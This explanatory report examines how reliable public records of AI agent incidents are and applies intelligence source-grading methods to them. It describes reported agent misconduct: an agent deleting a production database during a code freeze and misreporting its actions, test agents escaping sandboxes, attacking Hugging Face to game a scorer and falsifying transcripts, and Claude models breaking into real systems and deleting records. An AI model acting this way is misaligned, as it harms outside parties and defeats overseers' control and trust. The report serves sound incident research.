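# How reliable is the public evidence on real-world AI agent incidents?

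## What an AI agent incident is and who keeps the public record

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, permissions or accounts to carry out multi-step tasks, rather than only producing text. For example, a coding agent runs commands on a company's servers, and a browser agent fills in web forms. When an agent deletes the wrong data or files something it should not have, the event may end up in one of several public lists of AI incidents. The main list keepers are a nonprofit, a university, a security vendor, an independent evaluator and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Security teams and officials use the lists to judge which risks are real.

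An entry in such a list is more often an editor's summary of a news story about someone else's account than the direct observation it appears to be. Readers therefore need to ask who saw the agent do what the entry describes.

The evidence is fairly good for one much-discussed incident, but much weaker for many other entries in the public record. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database (the live data behind a running service) of a firm called SaaStr during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt this and many other incidents offline to test their reported causes. According to their summary, the user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, the agent misreported its own actions, and Replit's chief executive confirmed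 the deletion. The evidence for the deletion therefore comes from a customer who saw the damage and a company that could check its own systems.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident | A specific event in which an AI system allegedly helped cause harm or near harm | The Replit deletion |
| Hazard | A potential harm with no harmful event yet; the AI Incident Database calls this an issue | Researchers show that a crafted email can make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, and nobody documents a victim |
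| Report | One document about an incident, which may have many | A single news story about the Replit deletion |
| Originating source | The person or body whose own access to the event a claim rests on | The SaaStr user who found the data gone |
| Derivative report | A report that repeats another without new access to the event | A newsletter post relaying another outlet's scoop |
| Independent sources | Sources that learned of the event by separate routes, so that an error in one does not cause the same error in the other | A customer who finds rows missing and an engineer who reads the server log |

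The Copilot example comes from Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), who use it in *The Agent Incident Registry* to show where the first two rows divide. The paper they cite for the exploit has "real-world exploit" in its title, but they code it as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. They keep "realized harm" for cases like Replit, where someone suffered a consequence.

Marcus's newsletter post, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), passed on an Axios scoop about OpenAI and other developers and added opinion and a headline. Everything known about the number of incidents still comes from Axios and its sources.

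Independence is the hardest of these to judge, because it can hold for only part of a story. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected this in late September and the department heard about it in early October. The police can presumably confirm from their own files that a tip arrived in July, but they rely on Anthropic for the fact that a model wrote it.

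The definitions in the table are not universal. Under the OECD's definition, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes in full, an incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. Something that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* ("super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent took significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromised the limits its operator had set on the task or on human oversight. This definition does not require outside harm.

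One case shows how much these definitions differ. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website in May and August. The model had been told to fill out a practice copy of a government form, and when the copy failed to load, it found and used the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Under the OECD's definition, this is arguably not an incident at all, but Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident.

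The definition of "agent" also varies. The three agencies count any system that takes in information from an environment and acts autonomously toward a specified goal. Editors at the AI Incident Database want evidence that the system took consequential, multi-step action through tools or delegated authority, and they do not accept a vendor's "agentic" label in place of that evidence.

### The main records

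The AI Incident Database is a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses a snapshot of the database from June 17, 2026, when it held 1,505 records. AIAAIC, another general repository of AI incidents and controversies, held 2,249 that day.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's basic distinction between reports and incident IDs. A report is a piece of evidence, such as a news story, a court filing or a company's post, which editors store with its own title, author and date. An incident ID is the editors' own short account of the event that one or more reports describe. Later stories, lawsuits and regulators' replies about the same event go under the existing ID. The database records publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm, and its editors do not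 independently adjudicate every factual claim. Atherton and McGregor write that an incident title is "not a finding of legal liability or technical causation".

The editors signal this with words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly", which are easy to misread. For example, in September 2026 the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, included a case that did not involve an AI agent. A source's headline announced that a former California police officer had pleaded guilty to illegally using law enforcement databases to track people. The editors wrote in their own title beside it that the officer "Reportedly" used a license-plate reader system to do so. They can use the same adverb for a guilty plea and for one person's social media post, so readers have to open the reports to judge how good the evidence is.

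A small group maintains most of the public record. On its contributor page, the AI Incident Database credits Atherton, its lead editor, with 902 new incidents. The next entry, "Anonymous", has 156. The record therefore depends a good deal on what one person reads and can find.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news stories and groups them into incidents and hazards. The OECD presents it as an evidence base for policymakers. Because the monitor relies on press coverage, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks how the share of coverage shifts among 14 themes. A theme's share can rise because more harm occurred or because editors became more interested in it.

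The AI Incident Tracker at MIT classifies reports from the AI Incident Database and does not collect its own. A language-model classifier, built and run by Arcola AI, sorts the reports by cause, risk domain and severity, and MIT publishes the results. The new labels may be useful, but the tracker is not a second source on whether an event happened.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, keeps a much shorter and narrower list, limited to cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 of these cases. METR observed 18 while testing models that developers had shared with it. Another 24 come from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany a model's release) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. The company that made the agent is therefore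 the original source for more than half the list. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

The Agent Incident Registry is the only one of these lists run by an AI security vendor, Enkrypt AI. Anaconda (2026), a software company, announced in August that it had acquired Enkrypt. The registry holds 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 through 2026. Each record needs at least one source that the curators fetched and a sentence quoted from it word for word. The registry's website describes it as "verified" (Agent Incident Registry, 2026). Kumar and colleagues, who built it, explain in their paper that the rule establishes only that a source exists and supports the entry, and that they did not reproduce or prove the events. Enkrypt has a commercial interest in agent incidents looking numerous and serious, but its researchers separate realized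 harm from demonstrations more strictly than most and warn against using the counts as failure rates.

### From event to policy

A claim about an agent typically begins as a first account of an event, then passes through press stories, a database entry, a count of entries, a threat model and a policy. People at each stage mostly work from what the previous stage produced. A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause harm, by what route, and how likely and severe the harm would be.

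The first account of an incident may come from an injured user, the developer, an outside researcher or the owner of a system that the agent touched. Reporters then shorten it and add a headline. Wang and colleagues traced one headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

That case was unusually inaccurate. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to collect 253 incident records from web searches and compare each with the most detailed source available, such as a company's postmortem, a security advisory or the victim's account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Two conflicted with their sources, including the Swedish story, and seven remained unconfirmed. The corrected errors may include some made by the collecting software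 as well as some made by the press. A confirmed record is one that agrees with its originating source, so if a company's postmortem is mistaken, a record that matches it is mistaken too.

Next, editors turn the stories into database entries, and other people count the entries. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for cases involving agents and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. It then checked the linked news reports and excluded 255 candidates, more than a quarter, some because the system was not an agent. A count of the search results alone would have included them.

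In the last two stages, people use the lists and take the entries as given. Enkrypt offers its registry to security teams as evidence for threat modeling. MIT's classifier sorts incidents by the EU AI Act's risk levels, and puts 5% in the prohibited class and 26% in the high-risk class.

A claim can also reach officials without going through most of this process. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a new White House task force said that developers must report such incidents immediately. Within days it had put an official in charge of designing a reporting process, and the three agencies published their practices the next day. This was too fast for databases and counts to have played much part, and the officials were responding to a developer's description of its own model.

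### Why agents are a hard case

Many AI harms leave public traces, such as a circulating deepfake or a court filing that cites nonexistent cases. But an agent does its damage over many steps in a session on someone's machines, and usually the only full record is the session's log.

Ezell and colleagues say an investigator would need the activity log (prompts, web pages and other material the model received, its reasoning traces, its actions), documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools it used. The public databases they examined, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, don't systematically collect any of this, because they draw on news articles and voluntary submissions. Public advisories on the Copilot exploit, for example, describe the attack adequately, but they don't show whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from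 the user's requests, or recognized the commands as malicious and complied anyway. These two faults probably need different fixes.

Logs also expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage altogether. Even a complete log is not always conclusive, because the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its actions.

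Developers sometimes let outsiders investigate an incident, on the developer's terms. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident over six days on OpenAI's premises. They state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Even simple details of the investigation are worth checking against the original source. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to July 13, but their own page gives the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13.

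METR has since also asked for systematic tracking by the companies and for outside experts who can run the models involved and analyze the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Someone evidently has to read the logs as well as keep them. Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) points out that once the Hugging Face attack was public, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The three agencies now recommend that developers collect and retain evidence, notify government and share information publicly, but the practices are voluntary. In early November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection and incident information sharing as future work.

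Researchers have two partial ways to study incidents without the logs. Wang and colleagues recreate an incident with and without its reported cause. In their copy of the Replit case, current models wiped the data in about half the sessions when the software's tests ran against the live database, but in none of 15 when the tests used a temporary one. This makes the reported cause credible but doesn't show what happened at SaaStr in July 2025. The research group Transluce instead looks for traces that agents leave on the public internet and publishes them in *Incident Investigations*. This evidence doesn't depend on a developer's disclosure, but it can leave the model and operator unknown, as in an October 2026 post about what may be agents searching historical newspapers across five archives.

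## How intelligence services grade a source and a claim

Outsiders rarely get to read an agent's logs, so they usually judge an account of an incident by who gave it and how well it fits what else they know. Intelligence officers face the same problem with informants' reports and intercepted messages. Many grade each item using the Admiralty code, also called the NATO system, which has a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the claim. An officer who considers a source completely reliable but finds the report only possibly true marks it A3.

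The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War. According to Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability*, the naval intelligence officer Ewen Montagu credited his director, John Godfrey, with devising it. SANS, a cybersecurity training company, explains in a guide to using the code on cyber threats that the Admiralty often received reports about the same observation weeks or months apart, and that a shared grading system let its staff compare them. Wikipedia's *Admiralty code* lists NATO and the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) among the code's current users.

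### The two scales

Services word the grades slightly differently. The table paraphrases the US Army's version.

| Grade | Label | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Reliable | No doubt about the source's authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a record of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; a record of mostly valid information |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubts, but the source has provided valid information before |
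| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubts, but the source has provided valid information before |
| E | Unreliable | The source lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a record of invalid information |
| F | Unknown | Too little information to judge the source |
| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources confirm the claim, which is logical and fits other relevant information |
| 2 | Probably true | Logical and fits other relevant information, but nobody has confirmed it |
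| 3 | Possibly true | Reasonably logical and fits some of the relevant information, but nobody has confirmed it |
| 4 | Doubtful | Possible but not logical, with nothing else to support it |
| 5 | Improbable | Not logical, and other relevant information contradicts it |
| 6 | Unknown | Too little information to judge the claim |

A grade of F for a source or 6 for a claim means that the grader has no basis for judging it, not that the source is unreliable or the claim false. Under the usual reading of the rules, a first-time source gets an F, however honest. This matters for AI incidents because many of the people who first report one, such as a customer who lost data, have never reported one before.

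A claim gets a 1 only if independent sources confirm it, so the grader has to find out where each story came from before giving that grade. If forty news stories all rest on one company's blog post, the company's claim gets a 2 at best. NATO's wording has been less strict than the Army's. A 2003 NATO standard reserved grade 1 for information from "another source than the already existing information on the same subject", but the second source may have heard the story from the first. NATO's 2016 label for the grade is "completely credible", so someone who grades from the label alone could give a 1 to a single account that sounds right.

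NATO tells graders to judge the source and the claim independently, because a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true. An engineer with a spotless record can misread a log, and a habitual exaggerator can post a genuine screenshot. Independent grading also guards against double counting. If a grader gives a claim a 2 mainly because its source is a B, the next reader sees two favorable grades that both rest mainly on the source's reputation.

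### What the US directives add

The Admiralty code covers one incoming report at a time, while the two US directives apply at the next stage, when an analyst writes an assessment that draws on many reports. Congress called for common standards in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The first version dates from 2007, and the director reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

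Directive 203 contains nine "tradecraft standards", one of which concerns uncertainty. Analysts have to use fixed terms for likelihood, each with a percentage range. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. Confidence, which is separate from likelihood, describes how good the basis for the judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the logic that connects them to the conclusion. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse the two.

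Another standard requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. Suppose a server log contains a deletion command from an AI agent's account. The command is information, but the conclusion that the agent deleted the data is a judgment that assumes nobody else was using the account. Under the directive, analysts should state such an assumption if their conclusion depends on it, and explain what would follow if it were false. They should also consider other explanations and name the evidence that would change their minds.

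Under ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form and attach a "source descriptor", a short note on whatever affects that source's quality. The note can cover the source's access to the event, its motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information and the chance of deliberate deception. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which ones the main judgments rest on, and which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. If a source may change or vanish, as a web post can, the agency must keep a copy for at least a year.

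Source descriptors would be useful in a public list of AI incidents, because a news story's title, author and date don't show whether the reporter saw the logs or read about them on social media. GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* describes a separate standard under which the intelligence agencies now apply similar sourcing rules to public material. But Directive 206 has agencies remove the sourcing information from any product they intend to release publicly, so a published US intelligence assessment of an AI incident would probably lack it.

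### How well people use the grades

Graders don't keep the letter and the number as separate as NATO wants. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that graders most often chose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 or C3. In 1978, Miron and colleagues found signs that graders take the letter as a cue for the number, but not the reverse. In a 2019 critique of the system, Irwin and Mandel suggested that B2 is also so common because it is safe for the grader, since it presents the information as valuable without sounding overconfident.

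Matching pairs can be correct. If a source's record is informative, good sources should produce true claims more often than bad ones, and A1 should be more common than A5. But the two grades should sometimes differ, and if a grader hardly ever writes pairs such as A4 or E2, the second character adds little information to the first.

People who receive the grades also interpret them inconsistently. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains two tasks. In the first, they saw reports about two camps with different grades, such as A3 and C1, and chose the camp more likely to be attacked. In the second, they gave a probability for each grade. A captain who had picked the A3 camp should have given A3 the higher probability, but in a third of cases the captain rated the two grades equally or gave the other grade the higher probability. The great majority of the captains were inconsistent at least some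 of the time.

In the largest of these tests, *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) recruited 74 intelligence analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, and then repeated the experiment with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades with no report attached. These were the four extremes (A1, A5, E1 and E5), plus either A3 and C1, or C5 and E3. For each grade, they used a 100-point slider to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

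The letter and the number mattered almost equally. On a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, the letter scored 0.51 and the number 0.48 among analysts, compared with 0.27 and 0.26 among the public. This is a little surprising, because the number is about the claim itself and the letter is only indirect evidence for it. Analysts gave the number slightly more weight when they compared A5 with E1 for accuracy, but not for the other pairs.

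Analysts gave the source more weight when asked how trustworthy the information was. They favored the better source in all three comparisons, even rating A5 (an improbable claim) above E1 (a confirmed one). The public favored the better source in two of the three. A reader who asks whether to trust a well-known company's account of an incident may therefore give it more credit than one who asks whether it is true.

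Kelly and colleagues also weakened one earlier criticism of the code. They asked several questions twice to test whether people answered consistently. In 2023 Mandel and colleagues had reported that analysts were less consistent when the letter and number pointed in opposite directions, as in A5. But the formula Mandel's team used to score consistency tended to produce smaller errors for answers near the ends of the scale, which is where people put A1 and E5. With a new formula, people were most consistent on mildly mismatched grades such as A3, and this also held in the 2023 data. The new formula is slightly biased against extreme answers. Of two comparisons that avoided this kind of bias, one favored the original finding and the other showed no significant difference, so the question remains open.

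All of these findings come from people who saw only the codes. Real graders and readers also have the report, which may change how they weigh the two marks. Samet's captains, who had plausible reports to read, relied more on the number than on the letter.

No one published a test of Directive 203 until it had been in force for more than a decade. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman ran two experiments in which people rated analytic reports against the directive's standards. The reports answered invented reasoning problems that contained all the information needed to solve them, so the researchers could compare the ratings with the judgments of the experts who had developed the problems. One group of evaluators had no training, and another had taken a basic course.

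Evaluators were at least fairly consistent with one another, and even novices' marks had at least a moderate correlation with the experts' verdicts. Training improved both. However, when Marcoci and colleagues added up the marks on the separate standards in two different ways, the same evaluations produced substantially different results. Even after training, single evaluators agree poorly with one another, and a reliable score requires the combined marks of at least three.

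### Objections and replies

Irwin and Mandel criticize the labels as vague. "Usually reliable" could describe a source that is right 60 percent of the time or one that is right 95 percent of the time. The Army's definitions of C and D both describe sources that have provided valid information before, and differ only in whether the doubts about them are "significant". Two careful people could therefore follow the rules and still grade the same source differently.

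Intelligence services could make the letter grades more precise by attaching percentages to them, as ODNI does with its likelihood terms, at least for sources with a long record. Irwin and Mandel propose a list of questions for graders to work through. Icard would replace the code with a nine-cell grid, with each cell described in words, that rates the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to compare such alternatives with the Admiralty code, so it is too early to say that any works better.

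A more serious problem, particularly for AI incidents, is that a source's past record may be a poor guide to the claim being graded. A company can report software faults accurately for years and still have a strong incentive to shade its account of how quickly its own safeguards stopped an attack. It may also know much about its model's actions and little about what happened to the victim. A single letter grade for the company cannot capture either difference, and a source with no record cannot be given a useful letter. Directive 206 provides most of the solution. If a grader records, for each claim, what access the source had and what it stood to gain, the letter can remain as background and matter less.

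Critics also object that the system's 36 possible grades, made from six letters and six numbers, imply false precision. US agencies have had similar trouble with confidence levels, even though they use only three. According to a National Intelligence University paper (2024) with information up to April 2019, Directive 203 never defined high, moderate and low confidence. Every agency put most weight on the quality of the sources, but only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Most products seemed to end up at "moderate". As early as 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for how likely a judgment was to be valid and letters for confidence in the source material, but it later dropped the experiment.

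The same paper questions how far two scales can be separated. It says it is nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then to express low confidence in that judgment. If the evidence is that poor, the analyst should not be almost certain. A similar limit probably applies to the Admiralty code. When a claim rests only on one person's word, the grader has to rely on some view of that person to judge whether the claim is probable, so the number given to the claim cannot be wholly independent of the letter given to the source.

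These are good reasons not to do arithmetic with the grades. Nobody has shown that A3 and B2 are equivalent, or that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 3 to 4. But readers without grades still have to decide how much to believe, and they usually don't write down why. A rough grade with a written reason is easier to challenge than the word "reportedly" in a database title.

We lack evidence that any of these practices makes conclusions more accurate. Marcoci and colleagues left that question to a later study, and Kelly and colleagues had no reports known to be true or false to check their participants' ratings against. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three tests that intelligence services have used: whether the analysis met the standards, was accurate, and made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle finds all three imperfect.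 An analyst can follow every rule in Directive 203 and still be wrong. The case for grading therefore rests mostly on transparency, which seems enough to justify grading public incident reports, because their sources often aren't assessed at all otherwise.

### Grading an AI incident claim by claim

There is a precedent for grading the public sources behind a list of events. Ackerman and Pinson (2016), in *Speaking Truth to Sources*, introduced a quantitative method for doing so at a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland. AI incidents need one further change, because a single story about an agent usually contains several claims with different evidence behind them. Five come up again and again:

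- the event happened;
- an AI system caused it;
- the system acted with a certain degree of autonomy;
- a particular person, group or model was responsible;
- a certain harm followed.

Each claim gets its own letter and number. The letter rates the reliability of the originating source, not of the outlet that published the story. A newspaper's good reputation is a reason to think it quoted an engineer correctly, but not that the engineer was right. A note beside the grade states what the originating source could see.

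In an invented case, an engineer at a dental wholesaler posts that the company's ordering agent canceled 1,200 customer orders overnight on its own, and that this cost the company $300,000. Two trade websites repeat the post. Three dental clinics that haven't seen the post complain to a local newspaper, and each has a cancellation email from around 2 a.m. The vendor that runs the agent then announces that the cancellation commands came from the agent's account, after an employee had told the agent to clear out old orders. Finally, an anonymous account claims that a competitor planted the instruction.

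The grader first separates the claims and traces each one back to its source. The grader excludes the two trade stories because their writers had no access to anything beyond the engineer's post, but keeps the newspaper story because it leads to the clinics, which learned of the cancellations from their own inboxes. The grader then notes each source's access and motives before assigning grades.

| Claim | Originating source and access | Grade | Reason |
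| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders were canceled overnight | The engineer, who saw the order system; the clinics, which received the emails | F1 | None of them has a record to judge, but they learned of it by separate routes |
| The agent canceled them | The vendor, which holds the logs | B2 | The vendor's earlier incident reports mostly held up, but nobody else has checked these logs |
| Nobody had told it to | The engineer, who did not see the agent's instructions | F4 | The vendor describes an instruction to clear old orders, though it has a motive to blame its customer |
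| A competitor planted the instruction | An anonymous account with no known access | F6 | There is nothing to check it against |
| The company lost $300,000 | The engineer, who does not see the accounts | F3 | Orders average $200, so 1,200 of them come to $240,000; the rest would have to be lost customers or repair costs |

The first row shows that a source graded F can still make a well-supported claim. The F means only that nothing is known about the reliability of the engineer or the clinics, and their claim is the best supported of the five. But the 1 applies only to the fact that orders disappeared that night. The clinics can confirm only their own missing orders, and the figure of 1,200 comes from the engineer alone, so a grader who wanted to use the figure would have to list it separately, probably as F2.

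Some of the claims also depend on others. The agent can't have canceled the orders unless they were canceled, so the second claim should never get a better number than the first. The same goes for autonomy, which presupposes that the agent was involved. Harm doesn't presuppose this, because the wholesaler could have lost $300,000 even if an employee had canceled every order by hand. Good evidence of harm therefore isn't evidence that an AI system caused it.

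Grades can change, so it helps to record what would change them. If the vendor published the employee's instruction and the wholesaler confirmed it from its own records, the claim that nobody had told the agent to cancel anything would fall to 5. If the instruction turned out to cover only orders more than a year old, but the agent had also canceled last week's, the grader would have to replace that claim with the narrower one that the agent went beyond what the employee asked. The grader would also have to reconsider the second claim if an outside investigator found that the agent's password had been used from an unknown computer.

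Another grader might reasonably put the third claim at 3 or 5 in the meantime. The experiments give little reason to expect one person's grades to match another's closely, so it would be worth having three people separately grade any incident that will be used to set policy. For most purposes, the written reasons matter more than the exact number. The first two rows are enough to include the wholesaler's case in a count of data losses, but it doesn't yet belong among examples of agents acting without instructions.

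## Incidents disclosed by AI developers and evaluators

In the invented wholesaler case, the vendor's statement was credible because the vendor held the agent's logs. AI developers hold the same kind of logs for their own models. In the summer of 2026, two developers and a government evaluator disclosed that agents taking cybersecurity tests had attacked outsiders' systems. These disclosures are good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of why they did it and what happened on the systems they attacked.

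### What developers can see and why they disclose

A developer can read the transcripts of its own tests, including its models' written reasoning, and can usually inspect customer accounts. It can also rerun a model to see whether the behavior recurs. It can't see what a command did on someone else's server or what a rival's models do. It also can't monitor an open-weight model, which anyone can download, once people run it on their own machines.

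The attack on Hugging Face shows how little a victim and an AI developer may each know on their own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff could tell what the intruder had accessed and that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model the agents ran on. OpenAI had transcripts that would have identified the model, but nobody there had yet connected them to the attack.

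According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board or what it implied. The lack of a disclosure from a developer is therefore weak evidence that no incident has happened.

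A developer's admission that its model broke into someone else's database deserves extra credence, because a company has little reason to invent a story that invites lawsuits and regulation. But developers often put admissions and advertising in the same post. When OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, it also called the incident unprecedented, stressed its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to them. Willison (2026), a software blogger, linked to a commentary in which Martin Alderson asked whether the affair was "a very bad marketing stunt". A stunt seems unlikely because Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but readers can accept the admission and still be skeptical of the promotional language.

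Developers' claims to have caught incidents themselves call for the same caution. In its July 21 post, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true but incomplete, because the alert came on July 19, about a week after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face had gone public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. A developer that reports catching someone else's misuse of its model, as Anthropic did with the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in 2025, promotes its own vigilance more and admits less fault than one that reports an incident of its own.

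An account is also more credible if the developer could have kept the incident quiet. Hugging Face had hired outside forensic specialists, who might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published had noticed nothing, so it was under less pressure to disclose and could probably have kept quiet for longer.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can attack software. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and had meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The AI Incident Database lists this as incident 1604.

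Unusually, the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the incident first, in a notice on July 16, five days before OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's staff wrote the notice from their own logs, without knowing that OpenAI was involved. On July 29, Hugging Face published a fuller post-mortem, which Forlini describes as containing code and system evidence that OpenAI's 37-page report lacks. The July 16 notice is more independent than the post-mortem because OpenAI contributed to the latter.

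The explanation for the agents' attack on Hugging Face changed within weeks. OpenAI first said the agents attacked to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of starting to communicate, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could make those answers look legitimate. In its August post, OpenAI accepted that most of the agents already had the right answers, but it still listed looking up solutions as a primary reason for the attack. It added that its scorer didn't run the check the agents were trying to beat, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

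Accounts also differ on how many agents were first thought to be involved. Hugging Face described a swarm from the start, but Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) presents the investigators' figure as a correction to an earlier belief in "one or two agents". The lower number may come from OpenAI's first post, which mentioned two models, though each can run as hundreds of agents at once.

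The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. The seven agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behavior, how far the security compromise went or how well OpenAI responded. The data improved during the investigation. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit they received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They revised their findings substantially after each return visit, so the two-day investigation originally planned would have produced a noticeably different report.

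The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and cannot rule out that it misled them. They also couldn't simply trust the transcripts, because the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them. All the falsified entries they found were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

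### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, was the first public report of incidents 1627 to 1629. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Irregular, an outside company, built the tests. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

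In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

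Anthropic did not name the victims, and none of them appears to have published an account. The day after the disclosure, Sharma (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Incident* that the security firm StepSecurity was not the unnamed victim and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing. Outsiders therefore had to rely on Anthropic's word even to rule a company out. The dates are also vague. The AI Incident Database (2026) splits the disclosure into three incidents and uses July 30 as a placeholder date, although the earliest incident dates back to April.

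In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected the first. Anthropic's original search had missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. In the new assessment, Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, a detail missing from the July post.

Anthropic's largest correction was to its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models apparently believed that everything they touched was part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

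The change came from experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and these copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing.

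They also reran the research model. In July, Anthropic had cited the fact that this model stopped on its own as grounds for cautious optimism. But the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original good outcome may have been luck.

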